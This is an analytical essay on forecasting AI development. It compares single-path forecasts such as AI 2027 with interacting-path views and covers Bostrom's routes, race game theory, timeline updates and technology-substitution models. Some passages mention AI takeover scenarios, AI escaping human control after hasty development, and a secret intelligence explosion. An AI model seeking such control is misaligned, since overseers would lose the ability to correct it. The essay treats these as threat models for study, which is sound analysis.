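# Single-path and interacting-path forecasts of AI development

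## What is a development path, and what would it mean for one to win?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on which technologies they include, a choice forecasters often make without comment. A development path is a technical route to greater problem-solving ability. Examples include building AI agents, which pursue goals with little human direction, and copying a human brain into software. A single-path forecast covers one path and leaves the others out or holds them fixed. The most common one today is that AI agents will improve until they supply nearly all the capability that matters. An interacting-path forecast covers several paths and how progress on each affects the others. Forecasters of both kinds can agree about how good AI is now and still disagree about what to prepare for, because a slower path may change how the fastest one develops.

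### Bostrom's list of routes

The best-known list of paths to superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses the term to mean an intellect that far outperforms people in practically every field. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the book, lists his five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, better biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations.

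The first of these covers very different projects. In an essay for The Conversation, Bostrom distinguished a mathematical approach, which works out intelligence from first principles, from brute-force search with enormous computing power and from neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain, such as learning from reward, without copying any one brain. He preferred the mathematical approach because its builders would have to understand what they were making, whereas the other two could succeed with much less understanding. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of data. They combine an idea from biology with a great deal of computation, and developers did not derive them from first principles as Bostrom would have preferred.

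Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain. Engineers would preserve the brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He and Vincent Müller asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was picked by 46% of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors. The second group's view seems more accurate so far. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data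 as the main barrier.

Human enhancement, which means raising human ability through biology or brain-computer interfaces, covers two of Bostrom's routes. He had some hope for genetic methods, such as selecting embryos over many rounds, but doubted that interfaces would produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the study guide's next instalment, summarizes his reasons: implants carry substantial health risks, our eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels for information, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

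### How the list looks now

Twelve years later, the routes that researchers list are almost all within AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and describes four pathways to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and computing power, or they could find a new paradigm to replace today's. Many AI agents could form collectives. AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI, which is known as recursive improvement. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the same four pathways and describes the literature as converging on them. It cites Bostrom's book in support, though his five paths were different.

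Brain emulation and human enhancement are no longer listed as routes. Genewein and colleagues mention uploading brains only as one of the things that even a superintelligence might not manage. Brain-inspired hardware is still one candidate for the new paradigm, and Bostrom's networks and organizations remain, with AI agents in place of people. The lists differ partly because Bostrom was looking for ways to reach superintelligence from a world without human-level AI, while the DeepMind list begins once AGI exists, when there is little reason to include routes that bypass it.

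With large trained models in the lead, much of the remaining variety lies in how people use them. An AI tool answers, predicts or designs on request and leaves decisions and actions to people, like a system that proposes drug molecules for a chemist to judge. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers built one of two scenarios for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, around such tools. They hypothesize that tools with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. An AI agent, by contrast, works toward a given goal over many steps. Given a bug report, for example, it finds the fault, rewrites the code, tests the repair and submits it.

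Augmentation is the use of AI to make people more capable at their own work. The person and the machine do better together, as when a lawyer uses a model to find precedents and then decides how to argue the case. An agent collective is a group of AI agents whose joint work exceeds what any one of them can do. Genewein and colleagues give the fully automated corporation as an example, and they think collectives could be designed deliberately or grow out of markets in which agents trade services. They leave open how much copies of one model can gain by working together, since much of the strength of human groups comes from having different specialists.

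The same trained model can be part of a tool, an agent, a lawyer's workflow and a collective, so the number of paths depends on how one defines them. Trained neural networks, counted as one path, have beaten emulation and enhancement, at least for now, but if agents, tools and augmentation count as separate paths, none has won yet. A forecaster has to define the paths before predicting that one will dominate, because the same future could make that prediction true under one definition and false under another.

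### Three claims inside "winner-take-all"

People who call AI winner-take-all may be making any of three claims. The capability claim is that one path will supply nearly all the capability that matters. The control claim is that one company, state or AI system will gain lasting control over the others. The market claim is that one product will take nearly all the customers.

Writers on the race to AGI mostly take winning to mean gaining control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the payoffs as "strictly winner-takes-all" and predicts that whoever reaches AGI first will effectively end the runner-up's sovereignty. The underlying idea is Bostrom's notion of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. An actor that used such a lead to make its position permanent would create a singleton,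 which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that finishing first brings control. They describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Domination may require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that an actor at some level N can dominate everyone at level N−1. A 15-level lead would be hard to gain and keep, because rivals can train on the leader's outputs, steal the model or sabotage the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI very rapidly, might produce such a lead anyway. But hasty development also raises the chance that no human actor controls the result, in which case nobody has won in the intended sense.

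Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this is conclusive, and the disagreement seems to become a disagreement about speed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the same point in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

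In practice, the three claims do not always hold together. In the first half of 2026, many rival developers were on one path. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503 in March on a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. Under the standard formula for such ratings, that 22-point spread means voters would prefer the top model to the fourth about 53% of the time. The research group Epoch AI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months over the early part of the year, and that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. All of these models are large trained neural networks, so the capability claim can hold, if paths are defined broadly, while control remains unsettled.

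These figures are weaker evidence about the market, because two products of equal quality can have very unequal sales, and human votes on chat answers are a narrow test of quality. Chatham House, the London policy institute, does expect that one or two actors may find it harder to dominate the industry as the EU, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine build up AI for defence. As for control, a lag of four or seven months is small if models improve steadily, but it could be very large if AI research sped up several-fold.

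In the reverse case, one owner controls several paths. A company could run the best agents, sell the leading design tools and own the only laboratory able to scan a whole brain. The company may then have won even though no single path has. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader still, since it includes a democratic world republic and allows for an enormous variety of independent agents within it. Every path on his list could flourish under such a singleton. He even allows for a singleton that arises when a single self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere, which need not involve a winning technology.

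Market dominance and control can just as easily occur separately. A government could gain a decisive advantage from a model it never sells. A chatbot could win nearly all consumers through habit and clever distribution while armies and laboratories use equally good rivals.

### What counts as an interaction

Two paths interact when progress on one changes the speed, cost, demand or safety of the other. There is a simple way to check. Suppose that work on path A stops tomorrow and everything else continues as planned. If the forecast for path B changes, A acts on B. The effect can run in one direction only, and it can be harmful or helpful. (Modellers can write it as a coefficient in a pair of growth equations.)

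Bostrom's essay contains two clear cases of one path affecting another. He expected work on whole brain emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation, because neuromorphic AI can borrow from a partial knowledge of the brain. A predictable link like this is called a technology coupling. He worried that people could build neuromorphic AI without understanding it, so the coupling affects safety as well as speed. He also argued that enhancing human intelligence would speed up computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner. He still favoured enhancement because he thought the transition would be safer with more competent people overseeing it.

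Effects on cost and demand are easier to find among the current routes. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. The advances in hardware and algorithms that help developers scale up a single model therefore also make it affordable to run a large collective. Success on one route can also reduce demand for another. The DeepMind team expect researchers to pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling, which implies that continued success at scaling holds the alternatives back. If Petrini and Erkers are right about tools, good tools would weaken the case for building autonomous agents at all.

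Two paths can advance together without interacting. Cheaper chips would help both brain emulation and language models, so the two might advance in step for years even if neither affected the other. Their progress would be correlated because it shared a cause, and a forecaster who mistook that for interaction would expect speeding up one path to affect the other. The paths would interact if the two fields began competing for the same scarce chips, because growth in one would then raise costs in the other.

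The distinction matters for Bostrom's inference that the existence of several paths makes it more likely that we reach superintelligence somehow. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five paths has a 20% chance of success by some date. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the paths are independent, but only 20% if they all depend on overcoming the same obstacle and so succeed or fail together. Interactions can raise or lower the probability, depending on whether an early success on one path helps the others or draws money and people away from them.

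### What a planner would do differently

Suppose first that the capability claim is true and nothing on the other paths affects the leader. A planner (anyone who allocates research money or writes policy) should then concentrate safety work on the leading path, watch its milestones, and leave slower paths for later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could reduce risk while people are developing AGI and superintelligence. Under these assumptions, the answer depends almost entirely on whether emulation can arrive in time.

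The control claim supports securing models against theft and managing rivalry between states. It also changes the apparent incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present these as a game between two powers, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. On the racers' view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the mutual race to 1 for its added dangers, and racing alone to 3 because domination may not follow. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly, it is still weakly dominant on their numbers, because a racer loses nothing against a restrained opponent and gains 1 against a racing one. But mutual restraint is now stable, provided each side trusts the other, so the planner's job becomes building that trust. *Superintelligence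 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a reason to treat the claim itself with care, since fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, even if that advantage was never available.

If the market claim is the only one that holds, the usual remedies of competition policy apply, such as keeping it easy for customers to switch suppliers.

Planning is messier if paths interact, because the planner has to judge a project partly by its effect on other projects. A grant for brain scanning needs an estimate of how much it will help neuromorphic AI, and a programme to build better tools may be worth funding for its effect on the later arrival of agents. In the discussion of the Foresight scenarios, a member of the project reported that people mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that keeps AGI possible for later while society learns to handle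 it. In a single-path forecast, such a stage is just a delay, but if paths interact, it could change the conditions under which agents arrive. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, offers its *AI Scenarios 2030* for stress-testing policy and warns that the future may combine elements of every scenario. A planner who took that seriously would test a policy on agents both in a world where good tools had already spread and in one where the agents came first.

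## Which AI forecasts follow a single path, and why?

Nearly every forecast that puts a date on advanced AI follows the same path. Developers train larger neural networks, the networks become agents that can write software and run experiments, and the agents then take over AI research and speed it up. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of the final step in 1965, long before this technology existed. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good's argument applies to any kind of machine, but modern forecasters have to choose one, and they often do so by choosing what to measure.

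### Computing power as the measure of progress

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The compute-based models it covers start from an estimate of how much computation human-level AI would need. The most influential of them, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, uses the brain's computing capacity as a guide. The forecaster then projects how much computation developers will be able to afford and looks for the year when that amount meets the requirement. Cotra's median was around 2050. Analysts who use newer trends in such models get about 2030.

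In 2023, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research, so the AI that can take over the next share arrives sooner. His model's inputs include how readily AI can substitute for researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much training improves. For a wide range of inputs, only a few years separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can replace researchers entirely in the model.

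These forecasts follow a single path because they measure progress in training computation, a sensible unit for neural networks but one that can't capture progress in brain scanning or embryo selection. Cotra's model uses the brain only as a yardstick for the computation required, so in the model a discovery in neuroscience could change that estimate but could not give AI developers a new idea. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, that modest changes in them can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has demonstrated that brain-equivalent computation produces general intelligence. Davidson's loop is a real interaction, but it connects AI development only to itself, and people appear in it mainly as the researchers whom AI replaces.

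### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. If the long-run trend continues, agents could complete week-long projects by the late 2020s. According to Sarma and colleagues, the faster recent trend could move that date up to late 2026 or early 2027.

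Forecasts that extrapolate what AI agents can do follow a single path by definition, because they count only the tasks an agent finishes without help. If a chemist gets twice as much done with a good design tool, the trend line doesn't change.

Estimated time horizons also depend heavily on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's set, though the author had expected it to be about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far bigger shortfall when it compares the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with new internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's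 internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario, discussed below, are more than 110 times both internal figures.

The stricter success rate and Naam's use of extrapolated horizons probably explain some of the difference between Redwood and Naam. I don't consider either ratio settled, but both suggest that an agent can be years ahead on work that a computer can check and still need a person for the rest of the project, a gap that a single curve does not show.

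### *AI 2027* and the models that followed

The best-known single-path forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story in which AI companies automate first coding and then AI research, and superintelligence follows during 2027. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which start from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, and three of them had median estimates of 2028, 2031 and 2031.

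Their organization, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates several times. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mostly because the group had improved its model of how AI speeds up research. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

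By August, the group preferred a new measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the simplest version of the forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

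The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of who took part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4. With the same doubling time, a starting value of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and a starting value of 4 gives autumn 2027.

Uplift measures augmentation, or how much faster people work with AI's help, but the AI Futures Project uses it to predict when people will no longer be needed. It can do that because it models the automated share of coding tasks with a curve whose ceiling is above 100%, so AI eventually automates every task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always stay better at some important tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. The group may be right, but the growth of uplift so far doesn't show which ceiling is correct.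 The choice of ceiling determines whether augmentation is a stage on the way to agents or a lasting path.

The group also ran the model using task length and, separately, the revenue of the leading AI company. All three versions gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo was struck that they had agreed "independently". I think they are only partly independent, because they all use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra training computation, and the same three people chose the parameters. The group itself calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

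Effects that arise outside software are mostly added to the model by hand. For example, the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, so Brendan Halstead caps the length of some of the slower simulated takeoffs to account for it.

The biggest revision came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate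 all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Other forecasters have revised their timelines too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

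Salvaggio is more sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report that gives a different reason for doubt. It argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated the research. These objections concern the speed of progress along the same path and don't introduce another one.

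### Surveys ask when, not how

Expert surveys seem to avoid assuming a single path, because the standard question names no technology. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues treat as the most recent large one, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, down from 2060 a year earlier. The survey defined this as machines that outperform people at every task. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. One reason for the 69-year gap is that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as developers to build them. Sarma and colleagues also cite the gap as evidence of how much the wording of a question affects the answer.

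A researcher who expects brain emulation to succeed in 2047 and one who expects language models to succeed that year give the same answer, so the published median doesn't show which approach each expected. The survey by Müller and Bostrom was an exception because it asked about approaches. The definition isn't completely neutral, though, because it concerns only what machines can do. A world in which enhanced people with superb tools outperformed every machine would never meet it.

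Newer questions are less neutral about which path AI will take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asks when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, as measured by METR. The median expert says 2030, the public says 2037, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, say 2028. This question is easier to settle than one about general intelligence, but everyone who answers it has to forecast the agent path.

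Forecasts on prediction platforms have also moved earlier. The community median for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement among several independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. It does somewhat, but survey respondents and platform forecasters react to the same model releases, so they can all be wrong together.

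Even the disagreements in the RAND review are mostly about one path. Its "scaling maximalists" expect today's methods, with more computing power, to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates", such as Yann LeCun, expect AGI to require new ideas, but ones that still build on deep learning. "Economic skeptics" may accept either view of the technology but still predict that the economy will change slowly. The review largely assumes that current trends in investment and improvement will continue.

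### Does *AI as Normal Technology* follow one path too?

The main rival forecast is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organizations adopt those products. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect this control to make up a growing share of human work. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

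Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers a wider range of technology than *AI 2027* does. They say in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that their views apply to everything people call AI, and that they would still expect slow effects if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

The interaction between AI and human ability is also central to the forecast. It is based on the view that human ability depends more on mastery of tools than on biology, so better AI often makes people more capable. For instance, if people and AI compete at predicting elections, both can improve as AI does, because the people can use AI too.

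I think *AI as Normal Technology* is closer to a single-path forecast in how it expects people to use AI. It expects tools and augmentation to supply nearly everything that matters, with people keeping control and independent agents never becoming the main source of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also resist combining their view with that of *AI 2027*, because they regard each as a coherent worldview and think a mixture would probably contradict itself. They accept that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. Averaging the two forecasts therefore gives a reader a date in the middle, but doesn't explain how tools and agents would affect each other.

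The market could still have a single winner. The journalist Derek Thompson summarizes their view that new technologies normally produce bubbles, winner-take-all markets and monopolies, with Standard Oil and AT&T among the examples.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which the two groups agree. Both expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect AI to be mostly a tool, and they expect that automating one part of AI research will shift the bottleneck to another part. Both accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI must not control critical systems, and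 that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Within a year, some of those shared views have changed or come into question. Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* group now gives a similar milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028. Both also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, but "not dramatically so". A doubling at one company casts some doubt on that, though the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would be roughly consistent with it.

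The remaining disagreement is about recursive improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive improvement will start in 2 to 10 years and invalidate most claims about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits are outside the AI system, such as slow institutions and limited access to real-world data, and that AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself recursively.

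The two sides read the same kind of evidence differently. Lifland and colleagues extend the lines on Anthropic's graph of how much of the company's research AI has automated, and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, which he says ship only moderately faster and still need their engineers. This is the same disagreement as the one about the ceiling on the automation curve.

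### The case for following one path

The best argument for a single-path forecast is that only one path has enough evidence to support a forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and performance has improved with computation in a regular way over several orders of magnitude. METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete cover six years. Forecasters have no comparable data for human enhancement or collectives of agents, so they would have to guess how those paths will develop.

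Investment is another reason some forecasts follow a single path. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Investment attracts researchers and pays for the data and chips that produce the next advance.

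A specific forecast is also easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. After METR's November report, the contribution of AI to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast with many loosely described paths would not have produced such useful feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology of 2026 "eerily accurate", although his predictions about its social effects were mostly not even in the right direction.

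That mixed record seems to me a fair guide to what the method can do. It works while the path stays the same and the question is about the technology, but it is much worse at predicting how people respond, which depends on tools, workers and regulators.

Investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies that invest most also publish some of the boldest forecasts, and a company may invest only because it fears falling behind. A path with little funding produces few data points, so it lacks a trend. This gives forecasters a reason to leave it out and perhaps gives funders a reason to keep underfunding it.

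A forecaster can still reply that uncertainty about the main path far outweighs anything a second path would add. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020, a change of about 40 years.

### What does a second path add?

How much a second path changes a forecast depends on each path's chance of success. For example, if the leading path has a 5% chance of success each year, the chance that it fails ten years in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years. If a second, independent path has a 2% chance each year, the chance that both fail for ten years is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. The second path would have about an 18% chance on its own, but it adds only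 11 percentage points because it changes the outcome only if the first path fails.

A second path adds less to the overall chance of success when both paths depend on the same cause. Suppose that each path keeps the same ten-year chance as before, 40% and 18%, but that neither can succeed unless investment holds up, which has a 50% chance. If investment holds up, the two chances must be twice as high, 80% and 37%, and at least one path succeeds 87% of the time. The overall chance is half of that, or about 44%, so the second path adds 4 percentage points instead of 11.

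Interactions between paths change their chances of success. If work on the second path produces ideas that help the first and raise its yearly chance from 5% to 6%, the total chance rises to 56%. If the second path instead draws away researchers and chips, and the first path's yearly chance falls to 3%, the total is 40%, no higher than it would be without the second path.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
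|---|---|
| Leading path alone, 5% a year | 40% |
| Independent second path added, 2% a year | 51% |
| Same individual chances, but both need investment to hold up | 44% |
| Second path raises the leader to 6% a year | 56% |
| Second path lowers the leader to 3% a year | 40% |

Bostrom's claim that having several paths makes superintelligence more likely holds if each new path does not affect the others. The size of the increase depends on what the paths have in common. Bostrom's paths have relatively little in common. A shortage of chips, for example, would do little to stop embryo selection. Google DeepMind's four pathways each look more plausible than Bostrom's, but they have more in common.

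Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of a long slump in AI, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash. A plateau in scaling could help the search for a new paradigm, but tighter credit would probably hurt all four pathways at once. So I would give Bostrom's argument less weight for today's list of paths than for his, even though today's paths are more likely to work.

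Slow, independent paths also matter less when the leader is fast. If the leader's chance of success is about 50% a year, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for 2027, it has a 75% chance of succeeding within two years. Adding an independent path with a 2% yearly chance raises the total only to 76%. Anyone who accepts the November forecasts therefore has a good reason to ignore slow, independent paths when estimating a date. That reason doesn't apply to paths that change the leader's speed. Lowering the leader's yearly chance from 50% to 40%, for example, would reduce its two-year chance from 75% to 64%.

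A total can also hide which path arrives first. In the original example, with independent chances of 5% and 2% a year, the slower path arrives first in about 14% of all ten-year futures. That is more than the 11 points it adds to the total, because in some of those futures the faster path would also have succeeded before the ten years were up. Someone who wants only a date loses little by ignoring those cases, but someone preparing for AI agents would be preparing for the wrong technology in that 14% of futures.

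## When technologies compete, does one usually replace the others?

To forecast that AI agents will make every other path irrelevant is to forecast substitution, in which one technology replaces another in the same use. This has happened many times, as when steamships replaced sailing ships, cars replaced horses, and memory chips replaced the magnetic cores in early computers. In other cases, the old technology kept growing for years after its supposed replacement arrived, or lost one market and found a bigger one. Technologies are often replaced in a single use, but much more rarely in all their uses.

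### Forecasting a takeover from two numbers

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed the standard model while working at General Electric. Let f be the new technology's share of the market, so that 1 − f is the old one's share. In the model, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rises in a straight line:

ln(f/(1−f)) = k(t − t₀)

The constant k sets the speed, and t₀ is the year in which the new technology reaches half the market. When the share itself is plotted, the straight line becomes an S-curve. Growth is slow at first because few people use the new technology, and slow again at the end because few people are left to switch.

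Two measurements of market share are enough for a forecast. If a technology has 5% of its market in year 0 and 10% in year 3, the natural logarithm of its share divided by the remaining share rises from −2.94 to −2.20, or about 0.25 a year. At that rate, it reaches zero (half the market) near year 12 and +2.20 (90%) near year 21. But small measurement errors change the forecast substantially. If the share in year 3 was really 9%, the 90% mark moves to about year 24, and if it was 11%, to about year 18.

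Fisher and Pry's model assumes the takeover and uses data only to estimate its date. *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, lists their assumptions: many technologies are competing ways to meet the same need, new ones often replace old ones completely, and the rate of substitution depends on how much of the old technology remains. In the model, the speed k stays constant once substitution has begun, so a technology cannot stall at 30% of the market.

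Fisher and Pry had evidence for these assumptions. *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz, 2018) reports that the pair examined dozens of substitutions, from margarine for butter to new steelmaking processes for old. They concluded that a forecaster could reliably chart the rest of the curve once the new technology had 3–5% of the market. But one of these substitutions later reversed. Margarine overtook butter in the United States in the 1950s, and butter regained the lead in the 2000s.

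Merchant ships fit the curve much better. Nakicenovic (1986) found in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* that steamships made up 1% of American tonnage in 1819 and more than 90% by the 1920s. The change from horses to cars took only a few decades. Even when one technology fully replaces another, the pace may vary because the makers of the old technology can respond. Writers on innovation call this the sailing ship effect. In a simulation by Dattee and colleagues, a burst of improvement in the threatened technology delays its replacement.

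### Five outcomes from two equations

In Fisher and Pry's single equation, the old technology has whatever share the new one leaves. *A Lotka-Volterra model for multi-mode technological interaction* (Pistorius and Utterback, 1996) gives each technology its own equation, adapted from ecologists' equations for competing species. *Multi-mode interaction among technologies* (Utterback and Pistorius, 1997) classifies interactions by how each technology affects the other's growth. In pure competition each slows the other's growth, in symbiosis each speeds it up, and in a predator-prey interaction one grows faster because of the other, while the other grows more slowly.

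A simplified version is enough to show how different the results can be:

x′ = x(1 − x − ay)

y′ = y(1 − y − bx)

x and y are the amounts in use of the two technologies, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. Each technology would grow to an amount of 1 if it were alone. The number a measures how much y harms x, and b measures how much x harms y. A negative value means help instead of harm.

If both technologies survive, growth stops when both brackets equal zero, which gives x = (1−a)/(1−ab) and y = (1−b)/(1−ab). With a = b = 0.5, for example, x and y both settle at 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

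| a | b | Long-run outcome | Possible historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both settle at 0.67 | Petrol, hybrid and electric cars, so far |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | y drives out x | Memory chips (y) and magnetic cores (x) |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | The early leader wins | Keyboard layouts, though economists dispute this |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Both settle at 2 | Harvested and machine-made ice, at first |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | x settles at 0.4 and y at 1.2 | Plywood (x) and oriented strand board (y), for about 25 years |

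Competing technologies don't necessarily replace each other. Two rivals that harm each other only mildly can coexist indefinitely, and their combined size reaches 1.33, more than either would reach alone. A technology disappears only if its rival, at full size, harms it enough to make its growth negative.

The second row corresponds to Fisher and Pry's model. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a market that starts full (x + y = 1) stays full. The logarithm of y/x then rises at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time, which produces their straight line.

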